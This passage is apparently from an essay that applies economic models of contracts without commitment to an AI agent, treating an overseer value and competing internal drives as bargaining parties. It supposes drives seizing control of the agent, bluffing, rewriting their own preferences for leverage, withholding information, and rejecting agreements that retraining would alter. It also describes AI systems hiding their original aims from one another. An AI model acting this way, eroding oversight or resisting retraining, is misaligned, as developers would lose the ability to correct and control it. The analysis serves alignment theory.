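Whether such a division exists depends partly on patience. According to Kocherlakota's *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1996), sufficiently patient people eventually share all their risk, while less patient people never do. A patient drive likewise cares less about one good offer and more about its average prospects, so it would accept a smaller share when the offer came. That would make it easier to meet both drives' demands at once.

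If each drive can demand half, the only division that always satisfies both leaves the overseer with nothing, and its share keeps falling towards zero, but ever more slowly. If each can demand 60 per cent but never at the same time, the overseer's share falls from 33 per cent to 20, 10, 5.7 and 3.5, and then by about a third with each further demand. The overseer can therefore satisfy both drives, but it loses almost all its influence by doing so.

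### When no agreement is possible

If each drive demands 60 per cent at the same time, no division can satisfy both, however committed the overseer is. In Thomas and Worrall's model of a firm and a worker, a contract ends whenever no terms would keep both sides in it.

An overseer that can leave makes this more likely. Suppose that when $B$ demands half, $A$'s fallback is still worth a third. A committed overseer can satisfy both and keep the remaining sixth, but if the overseer can leave for a fallback worth a quarter, the three demands add up to 13/12 and can't all be met.

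Such a conflict depends on what each party expects to happen if it leaves. In the village model, a breach ends the insurance for everyone, and each household lives on its own income. Those incomes never add up to more than the village has, so the households can always agree at least to keep what they earn. Likewise, if a breakdown left each subagent with some part of the agent's time, those parts could not exceed the whole, and the subagents could always agree on that division. The demands can exceed the total if each subagent expects to be the only one that leaves. Two subagents might each be able to seize 60 per cent of the time while the others cooperate, but they could not both do so at once.

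The drives might also leave together. In *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, Bold criticises earlier models for assuming that a whole group can coordinate on an agreement while a smaller group that breaks away cannot. If each drive could take 40 per cent alone but the two could take 90 per cent together, the overseer could keep at most 10 per cent instead of 20.

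### Can a larger starting share compensate the overseer?

The overseer could receive something like a firm's entry premium if it began with more than a third of the time.

Suppose the overseer starts with a share $x$ and the drives divide the rest equally. $A$ demands half in the second period, $B$ demands half in the third, and no offers come after that. The overseer's share is then

$$x,\qquad \frac{x}{1+x},\qquad \frac{x}{1+3x}$$

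in the first period, in the second, and from the third on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement is worth the following to the overseer:

| Starting share | Share in period 2 | Share from period 3 on | Equally good steady share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 25% | 17% | 18.5% |
| 60% | 37.5% | 21% | 25% |
| Almost 100% | 50% | 25% | 31% |

An overseer that could otherwise have a permanent share of a quarter would therefore commit itself only if it began with about 60 per cent. If it could otherwise have a permanent third, no starting share would be large enough, because it ends up with at most a quarter: $B$ finishes with half, and $A$ with at least as much as the overseer. The firm doesn't face this limit because it can save the money from an entry premium and spend it later, whereas the overseer cannot store time and soon loses any advantage it starts with.

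An overseer value instilled by training never chose whether to commit. Its starting share would come from the training, and nothing like competition between firms would adjust that share to its expected losses. The theory doesn't determine the share either, since Ligon and colleagues, like Marcet and Marimon, take the starting weights as given. Training could leave the overseer with far more or far less than it would have required to commit.

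If the offers keep coming, the starting share may eventually matter little. With demands of 40 per cent, an overseer that begins with 80 per cent of the time falls to 53, 34, 28 and then 25 per cent over four offers. One that begins with a third falls to 22 per cent, and both approach 20. This resembles Ray's finding that bargaining power often affects only the early phase of a relationship. Training could give the overseer a large share at first, but its eventual share would depend on how good the drives' fallbacks could become. To keep that share above 20 per cent, a developer would have to limit those fallbacks.

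The drives keep the weight they gain from a good offer, so they can lock in influence early, as Ngo describes in *Coalitional agency*. A committed overseer, however, cannot lock in its starting share.

A developer could restore the overseer's share by training the model again. Ngo raises the objection that training may change an AI system's goals without their consent, whatever they have agreed among themselves. If retraining after the two offers gave each subagent a third again, the overseer's share would double from a sixth. But drives that expected this would have little reason to accept the agreement. Suppose $A$'s fallback is worth a permanent half and retraining wouldn't affect it, but retraining would permanently cut $A$'s share under the agreement to a third, starting next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, $A$ would leave the agreement even if it were offered all of the agent's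 time in the current period.

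## Does a lasting reward for outside offers encourage parts to seek them?

Under the ratchet rule, a worker or a drive keeps its raise after the offer that forced it has lapsed. But a brief offer brings only a small raise, so the total reward is smaller than its permanence suggests. Workers and drives may still waste effort seeking offers, but they would do so even if the reward were temporary.

### How much a passing offer brings

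Suppose a worker earns 10 a period, has a discount factor of 0.9 and is indifferent between staying and leaving. A rival then offers her 20 for one period, after which she would earn 10 again. Leaving is now worth

$$20+0.9\times\frac{10}{1-0.9}=110,$$

while staying at her old wage is worth 100. If we ignore risk aversion, the firm can keep her by paying 11 for ever, which is also worth 110. The raise is permanent, but it is only 1 a period, and altogether it gives her exactly the 10 that she would have gained by leaving. In effect, the firm pays her a one-off sum in instalments.

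The raise is smaller if she dislikes uneven pay. If her utility is the square root of her wage, a wage of about 10.85 is enough to keep her. The raise is also smaller if she was not already close to leaving. The same offer raises her wage to 10.55 if she could normally earn 9.5 elsewhere, and to 10.10 if she could normally earn 9. If she could normally earn less than about 8.9, the offer does not raise her wage.

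A second identical offer also gets her nothing, because staying is already worth 110. If the firm had paid her the extra 10 at once and then gone back to a wage of 10, she would have had a reason to look for another offer. Making the raise permanent can therefore discourage repeated searching.

The ratchet does over-reward her if the firm mistakes a temporary offer for a lasting one. The firm would then raise her wage to 20 permanently, which is worth 200 to her, and couldn't reverse the mistake.

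### Why seeking offers is wasteful

Suppose getting the offer takes effort that costs the worker 4. She gains 10 from it, so the effort is worthwhile for her. The firm loses 10, so the two together are worse off by 4. She would spend up to 10 to get the offer, although it changes only how they divide what she produces. Her search would create value only if it led her to a job where she produced more.

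In a preliminary draft, Marimon and Rendahl (2009), in *Recursive Bargaining with Endogenous Threats*, model a partnership in which one partner can do this repeatedly. She receives one unit of resources each period, puts a fraction $e$ into outside activities and leaves the rest for the two of them to share. The outside activities add to a stock $h$, which improves her later offers. Her partner has no outside option and takes her choices as given. Leaving out chance events, the value of the partnership to her is

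$$V(h,\lambda)=\max\left\{\max_{e}\left[u(c)+\beta V(h',\lambda)\right],\ \hat V(h)\right\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is her weight, $c$ is what she consumes, $h'$ is next period's stock, and $\hat V(h)$ is the value of her outside offer. Under the ratchet rule, her partner matches the offer when it is worth more than continuing on the current terms.

Marimon and Rendahl apply the model to an employee who divides her time between working and looking for other jobs. She might also choose training that is useful to other employers over training useful only to her own. A sales representative, for example, can build personal ties with customers instead of strengthening the firm's relationship with them.

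The size of the raise depends on what she is expected to do afterwards. Suppose her offer is worth 60 a period and the partnership would yield 100 if she put all her time into it. If she does, a share of 60 per cent matches the offer. If she spends a fifth of her time on outside activities, there is only 80 to divide, and she needs 75 per cent. She therefore gains by announcing that she will keep looking elsewhere, collecting 75 per cent and then working full time. Marimon and Rendahl rule this out by requiring the new share to fit what she would choose to do once she had it, and they show that such a share exists.

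They also show that in a simplified case without chance events, where outside investment lasts for only one period, the waste ends after a finite time, because with a larger share she loses more by seeking offers and gains less from them. In an invented example without risk aversion, suppose the partnership yields 100 a period and she gets half. By giving up 30 per cent of one period's work, she can get an offer worth 60 a period from the next period on. She loses 15 now in return for future gains worth 90 today. Her partner also loses 15 now, plus the 90 that she gains, so together they are worse off by 30. If her share were already above about 58 per cent, she would lose more from the same search than she gained.

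Marimon and Rendahl call two assumptions indispensable: only one partner can seek offers, and the other has no outside option. They suspect that if neither side were bound, both might keep seeking offers indefinitely. An agent with several drives doesn't fit their assumptions, because a raise for one drive reduces the others' shares and gives them a new reason to seek offers.

The earlier example, in which two drives take turns demanding half of the agent's time from an overseer, illustrates both possibilities. After the first demand, each new one immediately gives the drive that makes it an amount equal to the overseer's current share. If the overseer is committed, that gain shrinks from 1/4 to 1/6, 1/8 and 1/10. If making a demand also loses the drive a fixed amount, that loss will eventually exceed the gain, although by then the overseer may have little left. If the overseer would leave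 rather than accept less than a quarter, each new demand gains a quarter, so the drives may never have a reason to stop.

### Refusing to match

A firm could discourage its workers from searching for outside offers by never matching them. *To Match or Not to Match?* (Postel-Vinay and Robin, 2004) studies firms that can commit to this policy. Once an offer has arrived, the employer would rather match it than lose the worker. But workers search harder when they expect their employer to match offers, which is costly for the firm. In the model, firms with low productivity refuse to match, while firms with high productivity match.

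In the working-paper version, *To Match or Not To Match?* (Postel-Vinay and Robin, 2000), a firm that matches outside offers will pay up to the worker's productivity. Depending on conditions, all firms may match or none may. Computed examples suggest that between these extremes, the labour market may divide into good jobs at productive firms that match and bad jobs at unproductive firms that don't. Marimon and Rendahl object that search in this model has no marginal cost, so each worker searches either as much as possible or not at all. The model therefore cannot show how a firm's refusal to match would affect a worker who weighs each extra hour of searching against an hour of work.

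Refusing to match outside offers discourages workers from seeking them because it prevents a bidding war. Suppose a worker earns 10 and produces 14. A rival firm, where she would produce 12, contacts her. If her employer matches offers, the two firms bid her wage up to 12, where the rival drops out and she stays. If the rival knows that her employer never matches, it needs to offer only slightly more than 10. She then gains almost nothing from finding a rival, so she has little reason to look for one. But if a rival contacts her anyway, she leaves, and her output falls from 14 to 12.

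Without a bidding war, refusal may not discourage search at all. If the rival in the first example would pay 20 for one period whatever her employer did, she could gain 10 by leaving instead of by staying, so she would search just as hard and the firm would lose her.

A drive's fallback is closer to that fixed offer, because nobody bids for a drive. If it can seize control of the agent for a time, doing so is worth the same to it whether or not the overseer would have given it a raise to prevent this. If the overseer refused the raise, the drive would then seize control, unless it had threatened something it would rather not carry out. The ratchet rule gives such a drive no raise, because it prefers to stay, provided that the overseer can recognise the bluff.

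The overseer would also have to commit to refusing a small raise even when granting it would save the agreement. A disposition to honour past promises doesn't imply this commitment, so training would have to instil it separately.

### A drive that changes itself

A drive could also become harder to refuse without finding any new opportunity. Suppose its utility is the square root of its percentage share of the agent's time, and it has a steady 25 per cent. Its fallback is to seize all of the agent's time in half of all periods, at random, and have none in the others. The drive values this fallback exactly as much as its present share.

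Now the drive changes itself so that any share below 40 per cent is worthless to it. It values full control as much as before, so its fallback is worth the same. But an overseer that wants to give it a steady share must now offer at least 40 per cent. If the overseer agrees, the drive is better off even by its old preferences. If the overseer refuses, the drive uses its fallback, which by its old preferences was no worse than what it had. A drive whose participation constraint already binds therefore risks nothing by changing itself, whereas one that had 35 per cent and the same fallback would lose if the overseer refused.

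A drive can also exploit the weights by strengthening its preferences. Suppose the overseer and two drives again start with equal weights and a third of the time each. If one drive doubles the strength of its preferences, and the old weights are applied to the new utilities, that drive's share rises from a third to a half. An outside offer that doubled its weight would have the same effect. Measuring every party's utility on a scale fixed at the start can prevent this, but it requires a reliable record of what each party originally wanted.

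Two AI systems that bargain with each other face a similar difficulty. One might claim that it will be furious unless it gets a larger slice of a cake. To rule out bluffing, each could agree to hand over its resources to a successor whose code both systems knew because they had watched it being built. This would help if the successor's aims were written explicitly in the code, but much less if the successor were a neural network that neither side could interpret. It also would not stop a system from making its bluff true by having a successor built that really would be furious, since inspecting that successor would confirm the claim.

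The two systems could instead base their bargain on the aims each had before it had a reason to change those aims, using records of its training and past behaviour. A highly capable AI might be good at reconstructing the other's original aims, but the other might be just as good at hiding them if it were equally capable. Behaviour from when the other system was less capable would be harder to fake. But if its behaviour had changed since then, its aims might have changed too, or it might only have learned to hide them.

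AI systems might reach better agreements if they learned to reveal their internal workings to each other, because they could then trust one another. But this would show only what each system wants now. The original aims of a single agent's parts might be easier to establish, because the parts share a history.

### What the other remedies cost

Verifying offers protects the firm against bluffs, but not against workers who waste effort getting real offers. Marimon and Rendahl suggest that a contract could deter this effort by tying shares to outside circumstances rather than offers. For instance, a worker's pay might rise whenever the market for her skills improved, whether or not she had an outside offer.

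However, a court may be unable to verify those circumstances. Marimon and Rendahl think their model of offer-seeking may be accurate for academics, whose productivity is hard to observe, but not for simpler jobs. The contract's estimate of a worker's opportunities may also be wrong. If it is too low, she leaves, and if it is too high, the firm pays to match offers that nobody would have made.

An overseer could similarly raise a drive's share when a deadline made its skills indispensable, but not when the drive had made itself indispensable by withholding information from the other parts. The overseer would need to tell these cases apart, and a drive that wanted a larger share would try to make the second look like the first.

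Making the fallbacks worse reduces the reward for defecting. In an earlier example, a drive that could take full control for one period and then keep a quarter of the time needed a permanent share of about 30 per cent to stay in the agreement. Suppose a safeguard blocks half of its attempts, and after a blocked attempt the drive gets nothing for that period but still gets a quarter of the time afterwards. A permanent share of 25 per cent is then enough.

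This remedy avoids departures, but it makes the drive depend more on the overseer keeping its promise. If the overseer broke that promise and cut the drive's share, the drive would have less to fall back on. A drive that foresaw this might put as much effort into protecting its fallback as it would have put into improving it. The remedy could also remove skills the agent needs from the drive, since these may be the same skills that let the drive act alone.

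Finally, the committed party can raise the share before anyone seeks an offer. In the partnership that yields 100 a period, raising the first partner's share straight from 50 to 58 per cent would cost the other partner about 81 in present value, compared with 105 if she sought and got her offer. She would also be about 6 better off than if she sought it, because together they would avoid the waste of 30.

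To do this, the committed party has to know how good the offers could become, and it may reward restraint that the other side would have shown anyway. An overseer would also have to give up its time immediately. If two drives could each eventually demand 40 per cent, the overseer might have to drop almost directly to the 20 per cent that it would otherwise have approached gradually, even if neither drive would ever have sought an offer.
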